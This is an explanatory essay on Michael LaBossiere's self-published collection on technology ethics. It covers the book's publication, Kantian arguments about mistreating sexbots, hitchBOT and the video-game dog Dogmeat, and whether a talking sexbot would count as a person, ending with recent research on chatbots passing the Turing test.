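# Michael LaBossiere's essay collection "Sexbots, Killbots &amp; Virtual Dogs"

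## What is the book, how does it relate to the blog, and who has read it?

*Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs: Essays on Technology & Ethics* is a short collection of popular essays by Michael LaBossiere, an American philosopher who teaches at Florida A&M University. The essays are about the ethics of new technology, including technology that nobody has built yet. A sexbot is a robot made for sex, anything from a simple device to the human-like machines of science fiction. "Killbot" is LaBossiere's informal word for a robot weapon, especially one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision. A virtual dog exists only as a character in software. The book probably came out in 2014, and LaBossiere seems to have published it himself.

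LaBossiere comes from Maine and took his doctorate at Ohio State University in 1993. He started teaching at Florida A&M University the same year and has been a full professor there since 2009, according to his staff profile, *Michael C. LaBossiere*. His early papers were mostly on metaphysics, such as "Substances and Substrata" and "Laws and Universals". As a graduate student he also earned what he calls his "ramen noodle money" by writing for the tabletop role-playing game publishers TSR (Dungeons & Dragons), R. Talsorian Games (Cyberpunk), GDW (Traveller) and Chaosium (Call of Cthulhu). He still writes game material. Cyberpunk and Traveller are science fiction games, so he was working with imaginary technology well before he wrote about its ethics.

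LaBossiere's popular writing began with a regular column, "Philosophical Provocations", in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, a British magazine for general readers. His first philosophy book, *What Don't You Know?* (2008), collects those columns under thirteen headings, one of which is "Technology and Ethics". *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs* is devoted to that topic. By then he was also writing *A Philosopher's Blog*, where he posts short essays on politics, ethics, games and much else.

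### Publication

The paperback's ISBN is 9781497484863. LaBossiere offers his philosophy titles under *Philosophy Books* on his website, through Amazon, as Kindle e-books or paperbacks. The bookshop listings omit the publisher, year and page count, and no library catalogue record has been found that gives them.

The ISBN is a clue to the paperback's publisher and year. CreateSpace, a self-publishing company that Amazon owned, published *Feather Dedicated to God* (2014) on 4 February 2014 with the number 9781495442063. AbeBooks (2014) has a second-hand copy of another CreateSpace title from the same year, with the number 9781499683905. Ignoring the final check digit, LaBossiere's number is almost midway between them, about 204,000 numbers from one and 220,000 from the other. If CreateSpace used its numbers roughly in order, his paperback is a CreateSpace book from 2014.

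2014 is a fair estimate, but it rests on only two other books, and a publisher can assign a number some time before printing. It also applies only to the paperback, since the Kindle edition could be older. The author's biography that accompanies the book gives a firmer lower limit. In it, LaBossiere mentions tearing his quadriceps tendon in 2009 and then writing a book about the injury, so the biography, at least, dates from after 2009.

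LaBossiere calls the collection a "short book", the same words he used for *42 Fallacies* (2010), a guide to errors in reasoning that runs to 59 pages on Kindle. Its successor, *76 Fallacies*, which he called "concise", has 134 pages. The essay collection may well fall in that range, but the available evidence doesn't establish its length.

### The published description

The most detailed evidence of the book's contents is a paragraph of sales copy, which the British bookseller Blackwell's prints as the "Publisher's Synopsis" and AbeBooks also carries. It is reasonable to treat the paragraph as LaBossiere's, since the book is self-published and the paragraph sounds like him.

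The book opens with the story of Cain and Abel. LaBossiere notes that the Bible doesn't name the murder weapon, but illustrators have often put an animal's jawbone in Cain's hand, perhaps an ass's, like the one Samson is supposed to have fought with. If the story is true and the illustrators guessed right, one of the first human uses of technology was a killing. Whether or not Cain existed, he continues, humans have used technology since the beginning. But technology is now changing faster than ever and often has moral implications, so he thinks it "seems worthwhile" to consider the ethics of "new and possible future technology".

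This is a modest argument, and LaBossiere does not explain why speed should matter to ethics. Presumably he thinks fast change leaves people less time to work out what is right after a device has arrived, so they had better start early. That is a good reason to think about machines that are nearly here, but a weaker reason to think about human-like sexbots, which might be a long way off and are covered only by the word "possible". The jawbone, meanwhile, is about as crude as a tool can be, yet it raises a moral question as grave as any in the book, so novelty can't be what makes a technology morally interesting. At most, novelty makes the question urgent, or makes an old question hard to recognise.

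The description also gives the range of subjects, "from sexbots to virtual dogs to asteroid mining", and the title adds killbots. Neither bookshop has a contents list, so it is unclear how many essays LaBossiere gave to each of these four subjects, what else he included, and in what order.

LaBossiere says the essays are for a general audience, and they assume no expertise in philosophy or technology. He deliberately kept them short so they could be read "perhaps while commuting to work or waiting in the checkout line".

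An essay short enough to read in a checkout line has room for one case and perhaps two lines of reasoning about it, with no survey of what other philosophers have written. The case has to be one the reader can picture straight away, which favours films, games and household animals over technical examples. The essay on virtual dogs is an example. Judging from *Virtual Morality* (2014), a reply posted on the blog woolerscottus, LaBossiere's blog version discusses Dogmeat, the dog that accompanies the player in the video game *Fallout 3*, and brings in Immanuel Kant's views on cruelty to animals. A reader can follow an argument about a dog in a game without having read Kant or played the game.

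The humour has a similar effect. The title puts sex robots and killing machines next to a pet, so someone browsing can see fairly quickly that the book isn't a textbook. LaBossiere's biography has the same tone: "He is also a blogger, but these days who isn't?" Jokes can keep a casual reader going through a page of Kant, but they can also obscure how far the author stands behind a position, which was already uncertain in LaBossiere's case. In the author's note to the 2008 book, he described philosophy as asking questions and entertaining doubt, and told readers: "If you find that you disagree with me, so much the better." In an essay written in this style, he may be trying out an argument to see where it goes.

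Steven, the only reader to review *What Don't You Know?* on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, wrote in May 2010 that the columns lost their edge when read together. He accepted that they were meant to provoke and could see the value of many of them individually in a magazine, but he thought the quick, conversational manner had produced "far too many straw men". This is one person's opinion of a different book, but the sexbots collection appears to be constructed the same way, and a reader who goes through it in one sitting might well feel the same. LaBossiere's advice to read it in odd moments therefore seems sensible.

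### From blog to book

LaBossiere's website divides his books of short pieces into two groups. *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs* is one of six titles under "Other Philosophy Books", which he describes as "Books with a focused topic". The others include *Envy & Class Warfare* and a collection on metaphysics and epistemology. He describes the second group, "A Philosopher's Blog Collections", as "Collected essays from my blog". It has twelve volumes, most of them covering a single year.

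The yearly volumes are close to an archive. In *A Philosopher's Blog 2024 Available on Amazon*, LaBossiere (2024) described that year's book as essays from the 2024 postings, on subjects from trans athletes to the metaphysics of love across possible worlds, at 99 cents on Kindle. The 2025 volume has hundreds of entries, and in *A Philosopher's Blog 2025* LaBossiere advertises artificial intelligence, voting rights, Dungeons & Dragons and the ethics of space mining among its subjects. A themed book takes more work, because he has to choose pieces that belong together, put them in order and perhaps write an introduction. The Cain and Abel passage could be such an introduction, or it could be only sales copy.

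The essays in *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs* probably came from the blog, and the two likely share a good deal of text, though LaBossiere does not say so in the book's description or on his website. The evidence is circumstantial. He has written blog essays on the subjects named in the title and description. He had made a book out of columns before, and he has made many out of blog posts since. The dates also fit, since the Dogmeat essay was already on *Talking Philosophy*, the blog of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, when the woolerscottus reply appeared on 15 May 2014.

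It is unknown how much LaBossiere revised the blog posts for the book. He may have pasted them in unchanged, corrected them lightly, or merged several posts on one subject into a longer essay. Comparing a printed page with the matching post would settle this, but no extract that would allow the comparison is in circulation. LaBossiere also returns to old subjects, as the space-mining essay in the 2025 volume shows, so a blog essay on a subject the book covers may be an earlier version of the book's text or a rewrite from a decade later. Either way, it is good evidence of what he thinks about sexbots or virtual dogs, but much weaker evidence of how he put the point in the book, or of whether the book includes a particular argument at all.

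### Readers

Searches found no review of the book in a journal, newspaper or magazine, and no library holdings, citations or Goodreads page. Readers may still have reviewed it. Kindle buyers would probably rate it on Amazon, which could easily have a few ratings, and a personal blog may have discussed it in a post that search engines no longer find. Academic journals seldom review self-published essays for the general public, so the lack of journal reviews is little evidence of the book's quality.

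A dealer in Hillside, New Jersey, lists one used paperback of the book on AbeBooks, so at least one copy has had an owner. A shop in Southport, England, lists "more than 20" new copies, but it prints them to order. A print-on-demand title can stay on sale indefinitely without selling any copies, so its availability doesn't show how many people have read it.

Goodreads figures for LaBossiere's other books give a rough idea of his readership. His website calls his fallacy books "popular", which is fair for small philosophy titles. *76 Fallacies* has 153 ratings, averaging about 3.8 out of 5, and six written reviews. The 23 reviews of *42 Fallacies* are mixed. Several readers liked it as a quick reference, one found more than half of it "painfully redundant", and another complained in January 2012 that "typos abound". *What Don't You Know?*, which had a commercial publisher, has 25 ratings averaging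 about 3.5. Goodreads has two author pages for LaBossiere, one with four followers and the other with five.

Subject matter probably explains part of the difference. A student who has to learn the straw man and the slippery slope will look for a cheap list of fallacies, and one reviewer of *42 Fallacies* wrote only "required reading". No introductory course requires students to read about virtual dogs, so a book of essays on speculative technology would start with a smaller audience than the fallacy guides even if it were the better book. Its lack of ratings is roughly what one would expect.

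LaBossiere's arguments have circulated more widely than the book. The only detailed response found, the woolerscottus post, addresses the Dogmeat essay as it appeared on the blog and doesn't mention a book. LaBossiere later wrote about the same subjects for academic presses. In 2017 he published a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Oxford University Press) on testing the moral status of artificial beings, meaning whether such a being can itself be wronged, and a chapter in *Experience Machines* (Rowman & Littlefield International) on the ethics of virtual beings. The select publications on his Florida A&M University profile include both chapters and a later book on fallacies, but not *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs*. The list is selective, so the omission is not a judgment on the book. Still, a scholar who cites LaBossiere on robots is far more likely to have read one of those chapters than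 the book.

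## Can it be wrong to mistreat a machine or virtual dog that feels nothing?

LaBossiere thinks it can be wrong, if the mistreatment makes a person behave worse towards other people. He borrows the reasoning from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who applied it to animals. LaBossiere has applied it to sexbots, a dog in a video game and a hitchhiking robot, and by 2015 he was calling it his "stock argument". These versions all come from blog posts, and no source confirms that the book uses the argument.

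### Kant's old dog

Kant distinguishes ends, which matter for their own sake, from means, which matter only for their use. He thinks rational beings are ends because they can choose to follow the moral law, and animals are means because they can't. In LaBossiere's account of Kant, animals are among the "objects of our inclinations", which have value only because people value them, so nobody can owe animals a duty.

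Kant considers whether an owner may shoot a dog that has served faithfully for years and is now too old to work. He reasons that a master would owe something to a human servant who had given the same long service, and that it would be wrong to turn the servant out or kill him in his old age. Since the dog's service resembles the servant's, Kant concludes that the owner has a similar obligation to look after the dog.

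Kant argues that an owner can't have a duty to his dog, because a dog can't judge and so can't be wronged. In what LaBossiere calls "a little philosophical sleight of hand", Kant says the owner's duty concerns the dog but is owed to other people. An owner who shoots his dog damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show to other humans. Philosophers call this an indirect duty.

Kant thought that how we treat a dog forms habits that affect how we treat people. As LaBossiere puts it, animals are "moral practice for us". Kant thought that cruel people often begin with animals and work up to human beings, and LaBossiere tells his students that Kant seems to have anticipated how serial killers develop. Kant thought kindness carries over too, and he praised the philosopher Leibniz for handling a worm gently, because someone who is gentle with worms will have more humane feelings towards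 people.

LaBossiere also remarks that Kant's answer seems "consequentialist in character", meaning that it judges the shooting by its results. If an owner could shoot the old dog and stay just as kind to people, the argument, in his version, would give the owner no reason to spare it. Most people would say that this ignores what the dog itself would lose. A machine that feels nothing has nothing to lose, so the argument may suit sexbots better than dogs.

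### Simple sexbots

LaBossiere was writing about sexbots by January 2014, when The Dish's *Can Robots Consent?* (2014) quoted him. Existing sexbots, he wrote, were "little more than advanced sex dolls", so a person could own one and have sex with it without committing slavery or rape. (A sexbot that could pass for human in conversation would be another matter.)

A later blog essay applies Kant's view to a simple sexbot, which is a very clear example of an "object of our inclinations." On that view, nobody can wrong the sexbot or the dog. Nobody can wrong a stone either, but Kant never told people to be kind to stones. So LaBossiere thinks a key issue is whether a sexbot is more like an animal or a stone.

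His essay doesn't give a test for whether a sexbot is more like an animal or a stone, but the argument suggests one. The dog matters because of what shooting it does to the owner, whereas kicking a stone presumably does nothing to the kicker. A sexbot is therefore like an animal to the extent that the way people treat it carries over into how they treat other people. A vibrator is presumably like a stone. A machine that has a face and a voice and flinches when its owner hits it is much closer to the dog, even though it has no more inner life than the vibrator.

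LaBossiere's conclusion is conditional. He argues that people should do something with a sexbot if it would make them kinder to other rational beings, but not if it would damage their humanity. He also allows that any sex with a robot might be damaging, in which case people should avoid it entirely. He doesn't say which of these possibilities is true.

Taken literally, the second condition could give someone a duty to have sex with a robot. But Flattery (2023) notes in *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights* that duties of this kind are "imperfect" for Kant, so people have some choice about how and when to fulfil them. Someone who wanted to become kinder could visit a lonely neighbour instead.

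LaBossiere compares sexbots with pornography to show that the worry about damage is serious. Critics of pornography often argue that it conditions its viewers, typically men, to behave badly in real life, or at least harms their character. A viewer only watches people act as sexual objects, whereas the owner of a sexbot has sex with an actual sexual object. LaBossiere reasons that if watching can do harm, it makes sense to worry about sexbots too.

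The comparison with pornography is fair, but it adds little support to the worry about sexbots because the evidence about pornography is itself mixed, as Flattery notes. The user's greater involvement with a sexbot could also make harm either more or less likely. Acting something out may train a person more deeply than watching it, or the machine's obvious artificiality may help him keep it separate from his dealings with people.

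David Levy, who also writes about sex with robots, used similar ideas to reach a more permissive conclusion. According to *Is It Possible to Degrade and Exploit Your At-Home Sexbot?*, an early 2014 article in Pacific Standard, Levy adapted Kant's contrast between humans and animals to sexbots, compared sexbots to vibrators, and concluded that using them for pleasure is permissible. In *Raunchy robotics*, Weiss (2013) says Levy takes a similar view of the law, holding that sexbots raise no more legal problems than vibrators do.

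LaBossiere uses the vibrator comparison to answer anyone who thinks the machine is a victim, and it is a good answer to them. It doesn't address Kant's worry about the user, because a vibrator doesn't look like a person. Flattery quotes a separate objection by Levy, from a 2009 article, that the comparison with animals is a poor basis for robot rights because animals can suffer and robots can't. This is less damaging to Kant's argument than it looks, because Kant accepted that animals feel but didn't think this gave them moral status. His reason for sparing the dog was the effect on the owner.

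### hitchBOT

LaBossiere considers the real case of hitchBOT, which Frauke Zeller and David Smith built to see how people would treat a robot that depended on them for lifts. He describes it as essentially a solar-powered iPhone in a human-shaped shell. It crossed Canada and Germany safely, but about two weeks after it set out across the United States on 17 July 2015, someone destroyed it in Philadelphia.

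An essay on the incident appeared on *Talking Philosophy* by mid-August. LaBossiere almost certainly wrote it, since he has since put nearly the same text on his own blog, with a new ending about AI. The destruction had upset some people, while others said the robot was trash that "got what it deserved". LaBossiere takes a middle position. He thinks the destruction was too bad, but that hitchBOT was only a phone in a cheap shell and people have worse things to worry about, such as murder. He still thinks the way people treated it matters morally, and he repeats his argument about the dog.

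LaBossiere is more definite here than about sexbots. He says it is reasonable to praise people who were nice to hitchBOT and to condemn bad behaviour towards it, because it was "a surrogate for a person". It had a vaguely human body, a cute name and a personality that its makers gave it on social media, which puts it on the same side of the line as animals.

LaBossiere's evidence is that it "makes intuitive sense" that being nice to hitchBOT would make people somewhat nicer to others, much as parents encourage children to play nicely with stuffed animals. He adds that people would also respond to the robot according to whether they were already nice, which is a bigger concession than he seems to notice. Kant's argument requires that attacking the robot make the attacker worse. If the vandal in Philadelphia was already cruel, the attack revealed his character and may have done nothing to form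 it.

### Dogmeat

*Fallout 3* is set in the ruins left by a nuclear war, and players can behave as well or as badly as they like. Kotaku's *Dogmeat the Emotional Center of Fallout* describes Dogmeat as a "moral compass" because he stays loyal whether the player is good or evil. Nightmare Mode's *Caring for Polygons* is a player's first-person account of finding him in a scrapyard and being surprised by how attached they became.

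According to the woolerscottus reply, *Virtual Morality*, LaBossiere asks in his Dogmeat essay whether people can have moral obligations to virtual beings and whether "virtually virtuous acts" are possible, and he argues from Kant that players should treat Dogmeat well. Dogmeat is a clever choice because he is so close to Kant's own example. A player who shoots him for fun is repaying loyalty with cruelty, whereas shooting a bandit is self-defense within the story. If games can teach bad habits at all, shooting Dogmeat seems likely to teach one.

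LaBossiere assumes that nobody can wrong Dogmeat himself. Reducing Suffering's *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?* argues instead that game characters and animals differ only in degree, since both are agents that emerge from simple physical operations. On this view, anyone who cares a lot about animals may have to care "a tiny bit" about the more elaborate characters. Even so, Dogmeat's own moral claims would be very small, and the effect on the player would probably still matter more.

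The woolerscottus blogger agrees with LaBossiere's conclusion but doubts his argument for it. Some evidence seems to show that people who are cruel to animals are also cruel to people, but the blogger finds "little conclusive evidence" of any such effect from violent games. The blogger therefore sets violence aside and argues that behaving badly in a game harms the player.

Its main argument begins with the claim that *Fallout 3*, unlike chess, can't be explained without the concept of real violence. Rescuing, loving or punishing a character also makes no sense without real moral feelings, so a player brings to the game the same feelings he has in ordinary life. He has to override or ignore them to be cruel to Dogmeat. If he then goes back to being decent to people, he is responding to the same feelings in two opposite ways. The blogger takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the idea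 that a healthy will is unified and "wholehearted", and concludes that this split threatens the player's moral character even if he never hurts anyone.

The blogger considers two objections in the reply. The first is that playing games may be like enjoying ice cream, a pleasure unrelated to what a person really cares about. The blogger answers that even ice cream becomes a small part of someone's identity if he keeps buying it, and mentions a grandson with Asperger's syndrome whose identity definitely includes video games. The second is that the player may be able to use reason to manage the split, because he understands that moral feelings are out of place in a game. The blogger accepts that this may be possible but doubts that it is always easy, since people don't always apply reason.

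That second concession seriously weakens the argument. Most players know that they are playing, as does an actor who plays a murderer every night. Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness may even favour the player. In the passage the blogger quotes, it concerns a person's higher-order attitudes, roughly what he thinks of his own desires. Someone who is happy to play a villain on Saturday night and be a good neighbour on Sunday has no obvious conflict at that level.

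Another of the blogger's arguments draws on work by the philosopher Bennett Helm. To be a person, someone must care about things and also care about what she cares about, and this second kind of caring involves pride and shame. A player who treats Dogmeat badly will therefore feel a little shame, because she is anxious that she is harming something she values, and the blogger thinks this kind of shame corrodes character. But her shame could just as well be a sign of good character. A player who feels no shame is more worrying, and the argument doesn't apply to him.

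The reply ends with the example of soldiers, who may suffer moral injury from the split between killing in war and not killing at home. But soldiers kill real people, which is enough to explain the injury.

There is also a case for letting players be wicked. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Moral Decision Making in Fallout* that *Fallout 3* makes players think about whether their actions are right, and so teaches what Aristotle valued as practical wisdom. If so, a player who shoots Dogmeat, regrets it and reloads the game may have learned from it. LaBossiere could accept this without giving up his argument, because he also thinks that what people do with objects is practice, and he would disagree with Schulzke only about what the player is practising.

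### Does cruelty to machines spread?

Flattery's version of the argument has two premises. The first is that if people regularly treat "sentient-like" robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly. The second is that people ought to avoid things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. The conclusion is that they ought to avoid treating such robots badly. A sentient-like robot only looks and acts as though it is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. By "badly" Flattery means in ways that would be wrong if the robot had moral status.

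By that definition, even ordinary use of a lifelike enough sexbot counts as bad treatment. Its owner has sex with it whenever he likes and it has no say, which would be rape if it had moral status, however gentle he was. This gives some support to LaBossiere's suggestion that people perhaps shouldn't have sex with robots at all, but only if treating machines badly leads to treating people badly.

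The philosopher Paula Sweeney doubts that mistreating robots teaches people to mistreat creatures that feel. People believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, and they know that a robot doesn't. Someone who gets used to smashing robots may therefore be learning nothing about how to treat creatures that feel. Flattery replies that moral reactions don't require a belief that something feels pain. He describes workshops in which the researcher Kate Darling had groups of people interact with robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos for about 45 minutes. After a break she told them to punish the robots, and they were reluctant. Then she told them to destroy the robots, and every participant refused, although they all knew that a Pleo feels nothing.

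More formal studies have found similar reactions. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported in two 2007 papers that people were more reluctant to hit a robot or switch it off if it simulated intelligence and emotion. In a 2009 study by Laurel Riek and colleagues, people who watched videos of someone mistreating robots felt more empathy for the human-like ones. A photograph can produce a reaction too. Christopher Bartel, a philosopher who writes about games, invites readers to stab out the eyes in a picture of someone they love, which they may hesitate to do even though the picture is only paper.

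These results are good evidence that people treat lifelike objects more like dogs than like stones. But Kant's argument also requires that people who regularly suppress such reactions lose them, and then treat humans worse. Flattery knew of no study that shows this for robots. Darling's participants refused to harm their Pleos, so we can't learn from the workshops how harming one every week would affect people. They might become callous, or they might learn to distinguish robots from people, as surgeons learn to cut into patients without becoming more willing to hurt anyone outside surgery.

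There is more evidence on games, but it is divided. A 2020 review by the American Psychological Association found that violent games were associated with increased aggression and with reduced empathy and moral engagement. A 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson found no such link. Flattery gives no effect sizes, and he accepts that nobody has conclusively connected games to real-world violence. He points out that the decisive experiment is hardly possible, since no ethics board would let researchers give people months of violent gaming and then the means to assault somebody. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of proof as disproof, but it gives no reason to believe in the effect.

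Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a better guide, because robots, like animals, have bodies. Research links such cruelty to violence towards people, but Sweeney objects that it doesn't show which causes which, and that a lack of empathy could produce both. Flattery accepts that this is likely in some cases, but answers that abusing animals may still entrench the lack of empathy. Dogmeat has no body, so on this reasoning the case against mistreating him is weaker than the case against mistreating a sexbot or hitchBOT. The blogger was right to want an argument that didn't depend on violence, even if the replacement has its own problems.

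Even good evidence that mistreating machines makes people treat others worse wouldn't settle whether it is wrong. Drinking and stressful jobs such as policing probably have the same effect, and hardly anyone would ban either. Flattery raises this as a difficulty for laws that protect robots, but it also applies to personal morality. A slightly greater risk of being unkind is a reason not to do something, but a person can have better reasons for doing it.

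Philosophers are still working on the general problem. *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma* (Luck, Montefiore and Bartel, 2025) groups sex dolls, social robots and game characters together as "artificial moral patients", which successfully imitate beings with moral status but have none themselves. LaBossiere's sexbots and virtual dogs fit that category.

If lifelike robots put their users' habits at risk, the simplest protection is to build fewer of them and to make the rest look and act less as though they can feel. Flattery recommends this for robots, but LaBossiere's essays don't consider it. Flattery allows exceptions, for example where a lifelike robot could provide health care that a plainer one couldn't. An exception for sexbots would be hard to justify, because their likeness to a person is much of what the manufacturer is selling. The same advice would be strange in a game. The designers of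 *Fallout 3* would have to make Dogmeat less lovable, and players would lose one of the few characters they want to be kind to.

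## When would a sexbot count as a person?

LaBossiere thinks a sexbot would count as a person once it could really talk. Until then, the only moral worry is how using it affects the user. After that, people could also wrong the sexbot itself. He held this view by January 2014 and was still posting it in early 2026, while he was rewriting his old sexbot essays. This evidence also comes from his blog rather than the book.

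### The Cartesian test

The test comes from the French philosopher René Descartes, who was asking whether animals have minds. The forum post *Descartes 17th century turing test* traces it to his *Discourse on Method* of 1637. Descartes took lifelike machines seriously, and in another book he remarks that when he looks down at people in the street, he sees only hats and coats, which could be covering automata.

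Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, perhaps asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out in pain if you touch it in another. But he thought no machine could vary its speech to reply suitably to whatever anyone said to it, something "even the lowest type of man can do". A doll that moans when squeezed would fail this test, however many recordings it contained.

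In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for computers. A judge chats by text, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell it from a human. LaBossiere treats this as Descartes' idea applied to machines and calls the language criterion the Cartesian test. By this test, a sexbot that talks is a person, while one that only gives automatic responses is a thing with no moral status.

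LaBossiere uses Descartes's test for minds to identify persons. This requires an extra step, which he supports only by saying that it seems reasonable to give a being that talks the moral status of a person. That is plausible for a sexbot that passes, but failing the test wouldn't show that a sexbot is a mere thing. Dogs fail too, and LaBossiere believes people can wrong an animal, for example by confining it cruelly. A sexbot that couldn't hold a conversation but could feel pain could presumably be wronged too.

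In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow asks about moral status more directly. He imagines a hospital emergency in which someone can save either a patient or an intelligent machine. The machine has the standing of a person if the choice is as terrible as one between two patients. Most people who have enjoyed talking to a machine would still save the patient, so his test is much harder to pass. But it is less useful to someone unsure about a sexbot, because it relies on the judgement that person is still trying to make.

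### Consent and ownership

LaBossiere thinks that if a sexbot passes the Cartesian test, it matters morally whether it freely consents to sex. In the early version that The Dish quoted, he says nonconsensual sex with it would be rape. In the later version, he adds that mistreating it would be as bad as mistreating a human, and that building such robots as sex toys would be equivalent to enslaving people for the sex trade.

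In another of the 2026 essays, LaBossiere doubts that a sexbot programmed by its manufacturer to "consent" would be consenting at all. He asks what the machine would have to believe or intend to understand what it was agreeing to, and he leaves the question open. The Cartesian test can't settle that question. A sexbot might talk fluently about any subject and still say yes to sex every time because its maker ruled out any other reply. A sexbot that sometimes refused and could leave would be better evidence, but a company that sells sexbots has an obvious reason not to build one.

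LaBossiere finds it ironic that the ideal sexbot is as human as possible, yet the closer a manufacturer gets to that ideal, the more wrong it is to sell or own the product. He thinks the problem applies to artificial intelligence in general. People want to own intelligent machines to do unpleasant work, but the more intelligent the machines are, the more they would be slaves.

LaBossiere's test looks only at behaviour, so a perfect imitation of a person would pass. He therefore couldn't accept a manufacturer's defence that it only wants to sell an imitation that isn't a person. The irony he describes also involves degrees, whereas a machine either passes or fails a test. He comes closer to resolving this in an essay on whether sex with a robot is cheating, where he compares "person-like" sexbots to animals, which aren't people but rank above objects.

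### Is it really a person, or does it only seem like one?

LaBossiere rejects the objection that an intelligent robot is still a thing, replying that it would differ from a human only in having been manufactured. In his view, its intelligence matters, not whether it is made of silicon or carbon. This seems right as far as it goes, since a baby would be no less a person if doctors could assemble it from chemicals.

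LaBossiere expects religious readers to object that a robot has no soul. He answers that we will have as much evidence of souls in robots as we have in humans, "no evidence at all". This is a fair reply to someone who infers souls from behaviour, but a believer who accepts human souls on the authority of scripture has a reason that doesn't extend to robots.

LaBossiere argues that abusing a sexbot that is a person may be no better than abusing a human, since the victim would still be a person, though a synthetic one. This is his answer to people who might say that it is better for evil humans to abuse sexbots than other humans. For simple sexbots, which can't be victims, he thinks a key question is whether the abuse would use up violent desires or strengthen them.

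The most serious objection is that a robot could pass the test without being self-aware. LaBossiere replies with the problem of other minds. I can observe your behaviour but not your experience, so I have to infer your awareness from the fact that you act as I do and I am aware. If a robot acts the same way, he argues, I should draw the same conclusion, and he attributes any refusal to "mere prejudice" against electronic beings.

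This reply is right that if a robot has a mind, it would be prejudice to discount that mind for being electronic. But what the robot is made of may still be relevant to whether it has a mind. I infer that you have a mind from more than your behaviour. You also have a brain like mine, which grew in much the same way and has the same evolutionary history, and as far as I know, my brain produces my awareness. A robot shares only the behaviour, so the inference that it has a mind is weaker.

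In an essay on robot slavery from around December 2024, LaBossiere answers that he has to judge the people he meets by how they function, because he can't tell whether they are organic without cutting them open. But he doesn't need to cut them open to conclude that they were almost certainly born, since no factory yet makes androids that could pass for human. Someone who buys a sexbot also knows that it is a machine.

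Biology doesn't rule out the robot's being a person either. Each of us has direct knowledge of only one mind, and nobody knows which features of a brain are needed for awareness. In *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) argue that even the main answers to the problem of other minds that work for humans and some animals probably won't work for AI. They are just as doubtful that anyone can show an AI system is *not* conscious. LaBossiere can therefore reasonably say that a talking sexbot might be a person and that this is a good reason to be careful with it, but he isn't entitled to be as confident about it as he is about his students.

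### Could a sexbot want the job?

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, accepts that future sexbots could be people and still thinks it could be permissible to make them. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, he had already defended robots that want to serve, arguing against what he describes as a consensus that robot servitude would be a new form of slavery. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he applies the idea to sex. He considers only whether being a sexbot is bad for the sexbot, and sets aside the effects on users and society.

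Petersen thinks the natural comparison between a sexbot and a human forced into sex work from childhood is misleading. What a creature enjoys depends on how it is built, which is why cats enjoy catnip and humans don't. A designer could make a sexbot that loves sex and wants little else. This wouldn't be brainwashing, because the sexbot would have no earlier desires to overrule. Its life wouldn't have to be mindless either, since it could write erotic poetry or do serious research on human sexuality.

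He takes the slavery charge seriously. He quotes Frederick Douglass's newspaper *The North Star*, which held that a contented slave is, if anything, a stronger condemnation of slavery. He agrees with LaBossiere that anyone who legally owned a sexbot of this kind would own a slave, and he would ban this. Customers could instead pay for a sexbot to exist without owning it, as parents pay hospitals to deliver babies, or the sexbot could owe the debt for its own manufacture and have the option of declaring bankruptcy.

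The philosopher Mark Walker objects that a robot built to want a particular job is a slave to that desire. Petersen replies that evolution built humans to want sex, food and air, yet nobody concludes that humans lack freedom. A sexbot could resist its cravings, as priests and hunger strikers do, and it would be wrong to stop one that chose another life.

LaBossiere's own definition of slavery supports Petersen's position. In the slavery essay, he argues that the claim to own someone defines slavery. Unpaid work and powerlessness don't define it, since the Ottoman Janissaries were slaves who earned wages and had considerable influence. By that definition, a sexbot that nobody owns is not a slave, whatever its designer made it want.

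Petersen's comparison with evolution is less convincing. A manufacturer would profit from a sexbot's desires, whereas evolution doesn't profit from human ones. The debt proposal makes this worse, because a robot that owes its maker the cost of its own body and wants to do only the work its maker designed it for looks a lot like a bonded labourer. Petersen acknowledges that indentured servitude can turn into ownership and says the law should protect sexbots as it protects humans, but the law would have to be very good to prevent that.

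Petersen also argues that a sexbot can't complain that its maker should have given it a better life, because a robot with different basic desires would be a different robot. The sexbot's only alternative was not to exist. He notices that the same reasoning would permit companies to engineer humans for sex work. He accepts this "intellectually" but admits that it still feels wrong to him. If reasonable people remain unpersuaded, he would rather not build sexbots, because he thinks the risk of creating a race of slaves is worse than never making some happy robots.

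Petersen gives little support for the premise that sexbots will have real feelings. He calls his appeal to the consensus among philosophers a "cheap shortcut". McClelland (2017), in a hostile review of the book that includes Petersen's chapter, calls the claim "one of the more scandalous passages". Petersen's conclusion depends less on the premise than it might seem, since a sexbot without feelings can't have a bad life either.

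### Have chatbots passed?

When LaBossiere first wrote about talking sexbots, a machine that could hold an open-ended conversation was science fiction. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a machine had passed the test. Their judges, who were students and people recruited online, each chatted by text with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa 3.1, given the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time.

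This is a clear pass by Turing's standard, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the test to identify persons. Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. The model was the same in both cases, and instructions about slang can hardly turn a thing into a person. Judges also chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, though it is a simple scripted program from the 1960s and very close to the talking automaton that Descartes wanted to rule out.

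Descartes' own standard is stricter, because it has no time limit and covers anything anyone might say. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, connects it to what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use, meaning speech that is unlimited in variety and suits the situation without being a fixed response to a stimulus. Chatbots are now very good at producing varied speech that suits the situation. They usually speak only when someone prompts them, but a company could easily make one that starts conversations, and that seems very unlikely to make it a person.

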